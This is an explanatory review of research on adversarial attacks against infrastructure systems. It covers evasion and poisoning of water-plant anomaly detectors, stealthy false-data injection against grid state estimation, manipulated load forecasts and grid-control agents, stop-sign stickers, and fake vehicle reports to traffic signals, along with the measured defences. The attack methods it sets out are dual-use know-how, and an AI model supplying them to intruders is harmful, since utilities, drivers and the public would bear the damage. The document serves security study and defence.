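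An attack can fail even when a detector has a blind spot for small changes. In a separate comparison on groups of one or two channels, where no exact blind spots existed, targeted attacks set off the alarm about half the time. Two neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind spots either, but targeted attacks found weaknesses in 24 to 39 of the 128 cases tested on each. Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the models. When attackers worked from substitute models instead, their attacks kept between roughly a third and all of the harm.

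Newer designs for water networks also struggle to detect concealed attacks. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a screening tool that sorts events on a simulated network into cyberattacks, physical faults, sensor faults and normal changes. It recognised 74 to 82 per cent of burst pipes. When an attack overran a pump and masked the evidence, it recognised only 8 per cent of cases in one round of tests and 25 per cent in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with Erba's, because the tool has to identify the cause of an event as well as detect it.

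A detector's ranking can depend on the attack. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), PASAD performed better than a traditional statistical test against a covert attack on a simulated fluoridation process. But Erba and Tippenhauer reduced PASAD's recall to 0.06 with a constant value.

Attackers can also poison the data from which the detector learns normal behaviour. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* by adding attack readings to the training data of 11 detectors for SWaT. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when the added readings amounted to 1 per cent of the original training set. Four simpler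 methods started lower, at 0.73 to 0.81, but never lost more than 0.07.

The test made poisoning easier in one respect. The team drew the added readings at random from SWaT's whole attack record, so some of them probably came from the same attacks later used to test the detectors. An intruder preparing a new attack would have to predict its effects on the sensors.

### Why published scores can mislead

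Many studies use a scoring method called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this as realistic, because a plant operator needs to know whether an attack set off the alarm and cares little how long the alarm lasted. Point adjustment is a reasonable way to count detected attacks, but it distorts the overall score.

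Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of readings at random. In an attack lasting 600 seconds, with one reading per second, the chance that it flags at least one reading is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. Point adjustment then counts every reading in that attack as detected. If attacks of that length make up 12 per cent of the data, as in SWaT, the detector has a recall of 99.8 per cent, a precision of 93 per cent and an F1 of 0.96, compared with an F1 of 0.02 without the adjustment.

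The same thing happens on real benchmarks. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites a finding that random scores beat every leading model on SWaT and WADI under point adjustment. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests calculating precision before the adjustment, which would lower precision in the example to 12 per cent. Random scores do less well under newer measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several of these measures on six other benchmarks and found that a single run of a random detector rarely scored close to the best real detector. Some of the measures failed when the random detector was run several times and only its best score was reported.

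The choice of threshold can also inflate a score. *Beyond Sharing* tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the best result. A utility has to set its threshold before the attack, without knowing which value will work best.

The attacks in the datasets are few and were designed by hand. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that the designers' expertise limits what such attacks cover. WADI has only 15 attacks, so catching one more raises the share detected by almost 7 percentage points. Results at one plant are also a poor guide to results at another. The method in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores an F1 of 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI, partly because three of WADI's attacks stay within the normal noise.

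A single long attack can also dominate the results. One attack in SWaT lasted about ten hours, roughly two-thirds of all the time under attack. If researchers counted readings rather than attacks, a detector that caught only this attack would have a recall of about 66 per cent.

Finally, the test attacks may resemble the data used for tuning. For most of their detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided SWaT's readings at random, so one second of an attack could help set the threshold and the next second could appear in the test. They acknowledge this, and it makes the clean scores a poor guide to how well the detectors would catch a new kind of attack.

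Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a more basic objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting network intrusions. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Training a detector only on normal data relies on the closed-world assumption that the examples cover everything normal and anything else is suspect. But harmless new activity keeps appearing on real networks, and analysts have to spend time on each false alarm. Even when an alarm correctly flags something unusual, somebody still has to work out whether it is an attack.

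Their argument is weaker for a water plant, where physics restricts what can happen and the same routines repeat every day. It still applies when an engineer replaces a pump or a heatwave pushes demand beyond anything in the training data. *HydroJEV*'s poor results on cyberattacks also illustrate the last point, because telling an attack from a fault proved harder than recognising most of the faults.

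### Defences and their cost

Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to their kind of detector, which learns only from normal readings and has no "under attack" category for adversarial examples. Erba and Tippenhauer's fourth detector offers a partial test of whether attack examples help. Its designers had trained it on both normal and abnormal data, but it resisted the false readings just as well when retrained on normal data alone. Its resistance came from comparing readings across different sensors and different times. When the researchers removed either comparison, simple false readings could bring its recall to zero.

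Checks based on physics make such comparisons explicit. Over a short interval Δ*t*, the level *L* of a tank with cross-section *A* should change by:

Δ*L* = (Δ*t*/*A*) × (inflow − outflow)

If water flows into a 10-square-metre tank 10 litres a second faster than it flows out, the level should rise by 1 millimetre a second. A sensor that shows the level falling is faulty or under attack. Engineers call a relation like this an invariant. It works like the allowlists in the previous section, except that software can derive it from normal data.

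*PIA* (2026) explains why these checks can detect attacks that a general model misses. Daily demand and pump switching cause most of the variation in a water network, and this variation hides a small manipulation. One pump's pressure at a given flow normally varies very little, so the same manipulation is large by comparison. On BATADAL, some attacks that barely registered on learned detectors pushed the physical checks to ten or a hundred times their threshold. An engineer can also trace a false alarm to the relation that caused it.

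Coverage depends on where the plant has meters. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) derived five invariants for SWaT, and 12 of its 35 attacks (by their count) broke at least one of them in more than 1 per cent of readings. Nine invariants covered 20 attacks, but the share of normal readings that broke one rose from 0.21 to 0.36 per cent. At one reading every five seconds, that is a rise from about 36 to 62 a day, though several would often belong to the same disturbance. They loosened their settings after the first five invariants missed the ten-hour attack, so the count of 20 partly reflects tuning to known attacks. On WADI, where the meters do not capture consumer demand, seven invariants covered only 3 of 14 attacks.

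Nijsse and colleagues intended the invariants to vet training data when several plants build a shared detector. In their simulation, three of ten plants submitted poisoned data. Excluding data with too many violations of the invariants prevented 78 per cent of the resulting loss in recall, and all the honest data passed the check. Attackers who knew the invariants could adjust their data to comply, and 38 of 60 adjusted batches passed. However, the adjustment alone roughly halved the damage. One batch included a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which an ordinary range rule might have caught.

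An intruder at a running plant can also make false data physically consistent. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) describes false sensor data that satisfy a water network's mass and energy balances, avoid detection and still raise costs or alter flows. The network's hydraulics limit what such an attacker can do but do not prevent the attack.

Operators could also combine several detectors. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate can reach 2 per cent. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms, but then an attacker has to fool only one. The benefit also depends on how different the detectors are. Erba and colleagues' black-box attack worked unchanged against three types of neural detector, so running all three would probably add little. Pairing a detector with a physical check that uses a separate sensor would help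 more, because the attacker would have to falsify that sensor as well.

### When a learned detector is worth having

A learned detector is an improvement when an intruder can disturb the process but cannot alter the readings that reveal the disturbance. Under those conditions, four of the five live attacks on WADI were detected. Operators can make those conditions more likely by sending some readings to the detector over a separate link, or by authenticating sensor messages so that changes are noticed. Erba and colleagues point out that full authentication would burden normal operation. A utility that can protect only some of its sensors could use the measure that Chebolu and colleagues propose to choose which to protect first. In their tests, ten checks in the order it recommended typically found four exploitable weaknesses, whereas ten random checks found none.

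An attacker can target the detector itself if all its data comes through the network it guards. Silencing it gains the attacker little if the plant still has its interlocks and staff still check the gauges, but a great deal if managers cut those back because the detector seemed reliable. If the detector can shut down equipment, an attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to stop the plant. Clumsy replays raised extra alarms in the BATADAL tests. Automatic retraining also leaves the detector open to poisoning unless someone checks the new data first.

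## What happens when the power grid's models receive false data?

An intruder can fool the calculation that control rooms use to estimate a power grid's condition by keeping false readings consistent with the grid's physics, as researchers proved in 2009. A similar method can fool a water plant's detector. Machine-learning models can now use grid data to forecast demand, judge whether the grid is stable and recommend how to reroute power. In simulations, false data have cut off customers and caused blackouts, but the simulated grids lack many of the safeguards that real ones have.

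### How a control room checks its meters

A control room cannot directly measure everything it needs to know. Its meters report quantities such as the power flowing through a line. Software uses these readings to estimate the grid's state, which in the simplest model consists of the voltage angles at its connection points, or buses. Differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. Engineers call the calculation state estimation, and its simplified linear form, the DC model, assumes that:

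z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of *m* meter readings, x is the list of *n* unknown state variables and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix that converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, and small errors mean that the readings never agree exactly. The software therefore chooses the state that fits them best. If all the meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate is:

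x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The software then subtracts the readings implied by the estimate from the actual readings to get the residual, z − Hx̂. A faulty meter usually gives a reading inconsistent with the others, which makes the residual large, so the software raises an alarm when ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ according to how many false alarms they will accept from ordinary meter errors.

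In a grid with one unknown, *x*, and two meters, where H = (1, 2), the first meter should read *x* and the second 2*x*. If the true value is 10 and both meters are accurate, they read 10 and 20. The estimate is (1 × 10 + 2 × 20)/(1² + 2²) = 10, and the residual is zero.

Suppose an attacker adds 1 to the first reading, making the readings 11 and 20. The estimate rises to 10.2, which implies readings of 10.2 and 20.4. The differences are 0.8 and −0.4, so the residual has a size of about 0.89, and a threshold below that will catch the attack. If the attacker instead adds 1 to the first reading and 2 to the second, the readings become 11 and 22. The estimate is now 11, which implies exactly those readings, so the residual is zero.

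### Why consistent false data pass the check

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this weakness exists in grids of any size. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc, for any list of numbers c, the new estimate is:

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

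This equals the residual before the attack. If the unaltered readings passed the check, the false ones will pass too, however large the error c. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the check would reject unaltered readings just as often as the false ones.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) published a longer version under the same title, which also covers attacks that only roughly follow this pattern. These attacks leave a small extra residual, which passes the check as meter error. In the two-meter example, with a threshold of 1, the attacker could have moved the estimate by 0.2 by falsifying only one meter's reading.

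The attacker needs to know H, which depends on the grid's current layout and the properties of its lines. Maintenance and equipment failures often change the layout, and normally only the control centre has the up-to-date version. The attacker must also tamper with the right meters or change their readings on the way to the control centre. In the two-meter example, the attacker must alter both readings, because every hidden attack has the form (*c*, 2*c*). In general, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find a hidden attack. With *m* − *n* or fewer, whether one exists depends on which meters they control.

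An attacker may need to alter only a few meters on a large grid, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby state variables. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, changing 10 meters was enough to insert a chosen error into one state variable. These results assume the DC model, which becomes less accurate as grids grow, so the same false readings could be less effective against the full nonlinear calculation. Other researchers have since designed an attack for the nonlinear model.

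Engineers derive H from physics, so this kind of state estimation is not a learned component. Learned components may still take its results as inputs, and researchers use the false data it would miss to gauge how far an attacker could alter those inputs.

### Load forecasts

Utilities decide which power stations to start partly by forecasting the next day's demand, or load. A utility can secure its forecasting model, but the model's weather data usually comes from an outside service. An attacker who corrupts that data can influence the forecast without touching any grid equipment.

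*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) applies this idea to recovery after a blackout. Operators of a local network reconnect customers in stages and need to predict how much power each group will use. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can query the forecasting model but does not know how it works. The attacker can alter public weather data so that operators draw up a plan that fails under the real load. An attack on a forecast can therefore damage resilience as well as normal operation.

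Some factories also use price forecasts to shift their electricity use to hours when they expect low prices. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tests two attacks on these forecasts. One kept the predicted prices closer to the original forecast, while the other caused errors two to three times as large. Stronger attacks caused larger errors but were easier to notice. After comparing the altered inputs at several strengths, the paper puts the limit for an unnoticed attack at 0.1 on its scale of attack strength.

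An attacker can also poison the historical records a forecasting model learns from. According to *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), records that inflate demand can lead to costly overestimates. The paper also simulates an attack that understates demand in the records and is meant to cause blackouts.

Earlier work gives clearer figures for the effect on cost and supply. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three types of neural network on hourly Swiss demand and used the forecasts to schedule seven simulated power stations with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. The attacker could change each temperature input by no more than 4°F (2.2°C) and did not know the model's parameters. One version of the attack used a substitute model trained on historical data, and the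 other queried the real model.

The attacks raised the average forecast error from 1.5–1.7 per cent to 9–13 per cent. Even a 1°F change in the temperature data moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, when demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), reported shifts of the same size from an attack that used only queries to the model.

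When attackers raised the forecast, the simulated utility started power stations it did not need. On some days, this added roughly a fifth to the normal daily operating cost, or four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. Lowering the forecast was more harmful because it left too few stations running. Over 10 weeks, the utility had to disconnect some customers on 19 days under the substitute-model attack and 22 days under the query attack. Power stations also failed to increase or reduce their output quickly enough on 63 and 60 days respectively. Chen and colleagues' table of failures has no matching count for unaltered forecasts, so some of these problems might have occurred anyway.

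The substitute-model attack had one unrealistic advantage, which was that its substitute was trained on the same records as the real model. The researchers acknowledge that the attack could be less effective with different or fewer records. The query attack did not need those records, but it would work only if the utility or its supplier let outsiders use the model.

### Stability assessment

After a fault, such as a lightning strike on a power line, operators need to know quickly whether voltages will recover and generators will stay synchronized. Detailed simulation can take too long, so researchers train models to classify the grid as stable or unstable from the first readings. If an attacker makes an unstable grid look stable, operators may fail to act in time. The opposite error could lead them to disconnect customers unnecessarily.

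*QSTAformer* (2025) tests attacks on voltage readings from phasor measurement units, which are precise, time-synchronised meters. The attacks change the readings by up to 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the normal voltage. Some simulated attackers know the whole model, while others have only limited knowledge. According to the paper, all three sizes of change fall within the normal error range for these meters, so a check for implausible readings might not catch the attack. The claim about normal error is more plausible for the 1 per cent change than for the 5 per cent change, which would be 20 kV on a 400 kV line.

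*AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) includes a method that looks for the smallest change that will reverse a model's answer. For a simple linear classifier with score *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, where the sign of *s* decides the answer, the size of that change is:

‖δ‖ = |*s*| / ‖*w*‖

A barely unstable grid has a score close to zero, so a small change is enough to make it look stable. Operators therefore face the greatest risk of manipulation in borderline cases, when they most need the model.

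Whether a drop in a classifier's accuracy interrupts supply depends on how operators or automatic systems respond. These models can also fail without an attacker. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) reports that they lose accuracy when operating conditions change. Such errors could also mask an attack. The paper's method for adapting the models improved accuracy by 0.5 to 5 per cent over conventional methods on three test systems.

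### Learned control of the grid's layout

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at a substation, which reroutes power. The number of possible layouts is enormous. Researchers train agents for this task with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward, for example by keeping the grid running at low cost. Many of the simulated grids come from a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, and they remain a major benchmark, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026).

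The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, proposed a set of tests and tried them on an agent running a simulated 14-bus grid. The attacker could falsify the agent's observations but could not alter the grid directly. Each of the 35 test runs lasted up to 28 simulated days, with a decision every five minutes.

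The researchers compared random meter errors with two deliberate attacks. In the gradient attack, the attacker estimated how each reading affected the agent's preferred action and changed the readings by up to 10 per cent at every step. They chose this limit because earlier work had claimed that state estimation would not detect changes of that size. In the other attack, a second learning agent chose when and how to interfere. Neither attacker knew the agent's internal parameters, but both could see how strongly it favoured each action, which is more than an outsider could normally observe.

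The gradient attack did little harm. It changed fewer than two of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, and the agent kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time. The learned attacker changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps and cut both reward and survival time to below 30 per cent of normal.

These results do not show that learning alone made the difference, because only the learned attacker could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A simple range check would probably catch the very large numbers, while a zero might look like a broken meter. Tjhay and colleagues did not report how well the learned attacker would do if it were limited to changes of up to 10 per cent.

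After one large disturbance from the learned attacker, the agent returned the grid to its undisturbed state in about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. But on average under this attacker, the grid took about 1,057 steps, nearly four days, to get from its lowest point to its fullest recovery, compared with 288 to 339 steps under random errors.

Earlier studies had found similar weaknesses. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) tested false observations on agents that controlled voltage or grid layout. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested a physical attack on agents that had won or placed highly in the competitions. In this attack, the attacker disconnects power lines, but the agent still receives accurate data. On a grid with 36 substations and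 59 lines, one winning agent normally kept the power on for an average of 738 out of 864 five-minute steps, but for only 35 when the attacker knew its parameters.

Keeping an agent's parameters secret offered limited protection. In a separate test, an attacker trained against one agent cut a different agent's survival from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, knowledge that would help against any agent running the grid.

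### Defences and their measured effect

The simplest defence against hidden false data is to protect some of the meters. In the two-meter example, an attacker who can't alter the first meter has to choose *c* = 0, so no hidden attack remains. On a larger grid, the operator has to protect enough meters to determine every state variable on their own. That takes at least *n* well-chosen meters, or roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus test. With fewer, an attacker can still hide errors in the variables that the protected meters don't determine.

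Independent measurements help in a similar way. Suppose the operator adds a third meter that should read *x* and sends its data over a separate connection that the attacker cannot reach. The attacker changes the first two readings to 11 and 22 as before, but the new meter still reads 10. The estimate becomes 10.83, and the residual rises from zero to 0.91. Phasor measurement units can provide such extra readings, though *QSTAformer* assumes that an attacker can alter those too.

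The operator can also change H, for instance by switching a line or adjusting its electrical properties. An attacker who uses the old H will then produce slightly inconsistent readings. If the operator secretly changes H from (1, 2) to (1, 2.2), adding (1, 2) to the readings produces a residual of only 0.08, which ordinary meter error could easily hide. An attack ten times larger would produce a residual of 0.83. In this example, the change limits the size of hidden errors but does not prevent small ones. A bigger change to H would expose smaller errors, but could also make the grid less efficient. Frequent changes might also create conditions missing from learned models' training data.

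For learned models, the main defence is adversarial training. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) recommends it as the most effective approach for load forecasts. Pan and colleagues measured its effect on grid control by retraining the winning agent against three kinds of attacker. The table shows how many steps out of 864 each version survived on average.

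| Agent retrained against | No attack | Random line cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring busy lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker increased the agent's average survival under that attack from just under four hours to almost 28, but even this best version failed less than halfway through the three-day test. The retrained agent also did better against the two simpler attacks, which it had not trained on, and prevented every blackout when there was no attack. Training against the simpler attacks did not help against the learned one. An operator could therefore retrain an agent on weak attacks, see better test results and still be no better protected against a stronger attack.

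Later results are mixed. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), adding an opponent lowered the agents' rewards during training but made them more consistent. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its own experiments that agents still struggle in adversarial settings.

Researchers can also use learned attackers to search for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) proposed training an attacker and a defender on the same simulated grid, where each responds to the other's effect on it. They hoped this would reveal attacks nobody had thought of, which a fixed list of tests cannot do. Such an attacker is still limited to the actions and physics included in its simulator.

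### What the simulations leave out

Most of these tests leave people out of the decision. Tjhay and colleagues describe an assistant that recommends an action to a human dispatcher, who can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for a better one, but in their simulation the agent's actions take effect without approval. Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators may notice an anomaly that the residual check misses. The simulations therefore probably overstate the damage when a dispatcher has time to think, but less so when the dispatcher routinely accepts the assistant's recommendations.

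The effect of a false forecast also depends on reserves. Chen and colleagues kept spare generating capacity equal to 3 per cent of the forecast, or about 240 MW for a forecast of 8,000 MW. If real demand was 9,000 MW, this would cover less than a quarter of the error, although stations already running might be able to produce more. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that real operators plan for specific failures and for bad days as well as typical ones. One of the simulated stations could produce 1,500 MW, and a grid designed to survive its sudden loss would need far more than 240 MW in reserve or from its neighbours. With enough to cover that loss, a 1,000 MW forecast error might not disconnect anyone, but it would use up most of the margin for the next failure.

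Protection relays are another safeguard. They disconnect a line or a piece of equipment when their own measurements indicate a fault, so a false forecast or a manipulated agent does not directly affect them. They also act much faster than an agent that makes a decision every five minutes. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) reports that fault detection took about 100 milliseconds in simulations of one wide-area scheme. Relays can prevent equipment damage, but disconnecting one overloaded line shifts its power onto others. Nazari and colleagues also warn that fixed relay settings work less well as local generation grows and power flows in both directions.

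Markets can also help expose a false demand forecast. In many electricity markets, suppliers use their own forecasts to buy power for the next day. If a grid operator's forecast were suddenly 1,000 MW below the total that suppliers had ordered, somebody would probably investigate. This check is much weaker if the operator and suppliers all use the same weather service, because an attacker who corrupts it could shift all their forecasts in the same direction.

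Some omissions make the simulated attacks look less dangerous than they might be. Chen and colleagues left out the limits on power lines, but those limits would give a real operator fewer ways to make up a shortfall. Pan and colleagues did not let the attacker choose any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid those lines. None of these tests combined false data with a physical attack, although the false data could hide the damage from the people trying to repair it.

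The tests also do not measure how hard it would be to gain the access they assume. Thapa and colleagues point out that security research often relies on offline tests and models that researchers can inspect, whereas operators run old equipment continuously alongside suppliers' software that they cannot see inside. These conditions could make a real grid harder to attack, because the attacker has to learn an unfamiliar, changing system. They could also make an attack harder to stop, because the operator may be unable to inspect the model or switch it off for testing.

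## What happens when road signs and traffic signals are manipulated?

Anyone can reach a road sign, unlike a power grid's meters. Researchers have made image models misread stop signs by putting stickers on the signs, but most such attacks failed when another team tried them on cars already on sale. Some newer traffic signal designs rely on reports from passing vehicles, and in simulations false reports have caused long queues.

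### Making a sticker work from a moving car

An attacker can change every pixel of a digital image by an amount too small for a person to see. This rarely works on a real sign, because a camera may not register such faint changes and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker also can't control the background, which shifts as the car moves. The car photographs the sign from many distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern that fools the model in one picture may not fool it in the next.

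Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a single pattern to work on average across many pictures. They photographed signs under varied conditions and added artificial changes in brightness and position. Slightly simplified, their method looks for the change δ that minimises:

λ‖*M*δ‖ + *N* + average of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*δ)), *t*)

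The mask *M* confines the change to chosen patches of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes. *N* penalises colours a printer can't reproduce. *J* measures how far the model *f* is from giving picture *xᵢ* the attacker's chosen label *t*, and *Tᵢ* moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in that picture. The researchers shaped the patches to look like graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

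Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. The first model they tested read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph, though sometimes only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it scored the speed limit at 37 per cent and the stop sign at 31 per cent. When the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, the model misread it in 84.8 per cent of the sampled video frames. A second model, tested with stickers designed for it, misread the sign from 80 per cent of the positions and in 87.5 per cent of the frames.

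These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had built both models and knew them completely, and they cropped each picture by hand to show the sign. With less careful cropping, the two models gave the chosen speed limit in 70 and 60 per cent of cases, but they still failed to recognise the stop sign in at least 90 per cent.

A car also has to find the sign in a street scene, which requires a detector as well as a classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed whether the stickers would work on a detector. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method and fooled a common one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the sign untouched but requires the attacker to reach each vehicle.

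### Tests on cars already on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both. The team tried to hide the signs from the cars with three published attack methods, including one from Eykholt's group. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

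Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector worked, a success rate of 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks carried over to unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, where each of two different sets of stickers worked in all three runs. The other three cars resisted every attack, so an average across cars is a poor guide to the risk to any one of them.

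The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They did not test whether a car would brake, and a driver who was paying attention could still have read the sign. They had to rebuild the three methods from published descriptions because nobody had released the code. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the research models.

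Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may well use different cameras or software in different models.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

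Three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. After the team showed one of these cars a sign for as little as one second and then removed it for up to a minute, the car still responded to the sign when it drove past the spot. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make such a car register a fake sign, but has to fool it at every moment when it could recognise a real sign to keep that sign hidden.

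If there are *m* such moments and the attack works with probability *p* at each, independently of the others, the chances of success are:

hiding a real sign = *p*ᵐ

faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and faking about 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to stop-sign attacks on research models. Eykholt's method hid the sign in 56.8 per cent of frames when the attacker knew the model, but the estimated chance of hiding it throughout the car's approach was 6.6 per cent. For another group's method, the estimated success of fake signs was 87.6 per cent on a known model and 64.2 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The team did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the fake-sign figures are still predictions.

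Memory can't fully explain why the attacks on real cars failed, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the car that two attacks defeated had it. The attacks may have failed because the cars used models too different from the ones the team used to design the stickers.

The slow test speed may also have helped the cars. The team drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park they used. A sign that a car can recognise from 30 metres stays in range for about 13 seconds at that speed, but for just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90 per cent chance of working in each second, it would hide the sign from a car with memory about 24 per cent of the time at 5 mph and 79 per cent at 30 mph. However, the camera would take blurrier pictures at the higher speed, which could weaken the attack.

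### Signals that rely on messages from vehicles

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a signal controller can use these messages to decide which approach gets a green light. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. In trials at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6 per cent. It uses an ordinary optimisation method, with no learned component, to calculate the signal plan that should cause the least delay.

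The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the radio unit in one vehicle. The unit could report a false position or speed in a message with a valid digital signature, because a signature proves only which unit sent the message. With I-SIG's default settings, one vehicle's false data increased total delay by as much as 68.1 per cent, making traffic flow 23.4 per cent worse than it would have been without I-SIG.

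The weakness came partly from limited computing power. The roadside computer had only a few seconds to make each plan, so by default it planned just two stages of the signal cycle ahead. It tried to serve every vehicle within those two stages, so a single fake vehicle reported as arriving late could keep a light green while everyone else waited. Planning five stages ahead largely solved this, but only when every vehicle was connected. The table shows how much total delay increased in simulations of a real junction, which used traffic counts from an hour of video.

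| Share of vehicles connected | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

When some vehicles have no radio, I-SIG estimates where they are from the movements of those that do. If one car reports that it has stopped far from the junction, the system infers a queue of unconnected cars in front of it, so one false message can add dozens of nonexistent vehicles to its estimate. In one simulated run, cars waiting to turn left filled their lane and blocked the whole approach. During that jam, about 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. The US government expected that, even if it required radios in new cars, 95 per cent of vehicles would not be connected for 25 to 30 years, so the system would be vulnerable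 for a long time.

### Learned signal controllers

Newer controllers use reinforcement learning, like the grid agents in the previous section. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) trained one on a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. Every 10 seconds, the controller received each lane's queue length and the delay of its longest-waiting car, then chose one of eight safe combinations of green lights. The average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 under a fixed timetable.

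The attacker could only add imaginary cars to the two lanes of one approach. In the most elaborate attacks, they trained a model to imitate the controller and used it to choose how many cars to add. In the simplest, they always added as many as the test allowed. The table gives the average wait in seconds for two limits on the number of imaginary cars.

| Attacker's method | Up to 10 per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
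|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, seeing one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitation model, seeing every approach | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Add a random number of cars | 9.8 | 16.2 |

Knowing more about the controller barely helped the attacker. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access to the controller's parameters caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, while one using the imitation model caused an average wait of 16.4 seconds. The controller had learned to prioritize long queues, so a false report of a long queue was enough to mislead it. Any controller that prioritizes queues could have the same problem, as I-SIG did without any learning. Better checks on the reports might therefore protect these signals more than adversarial training would.

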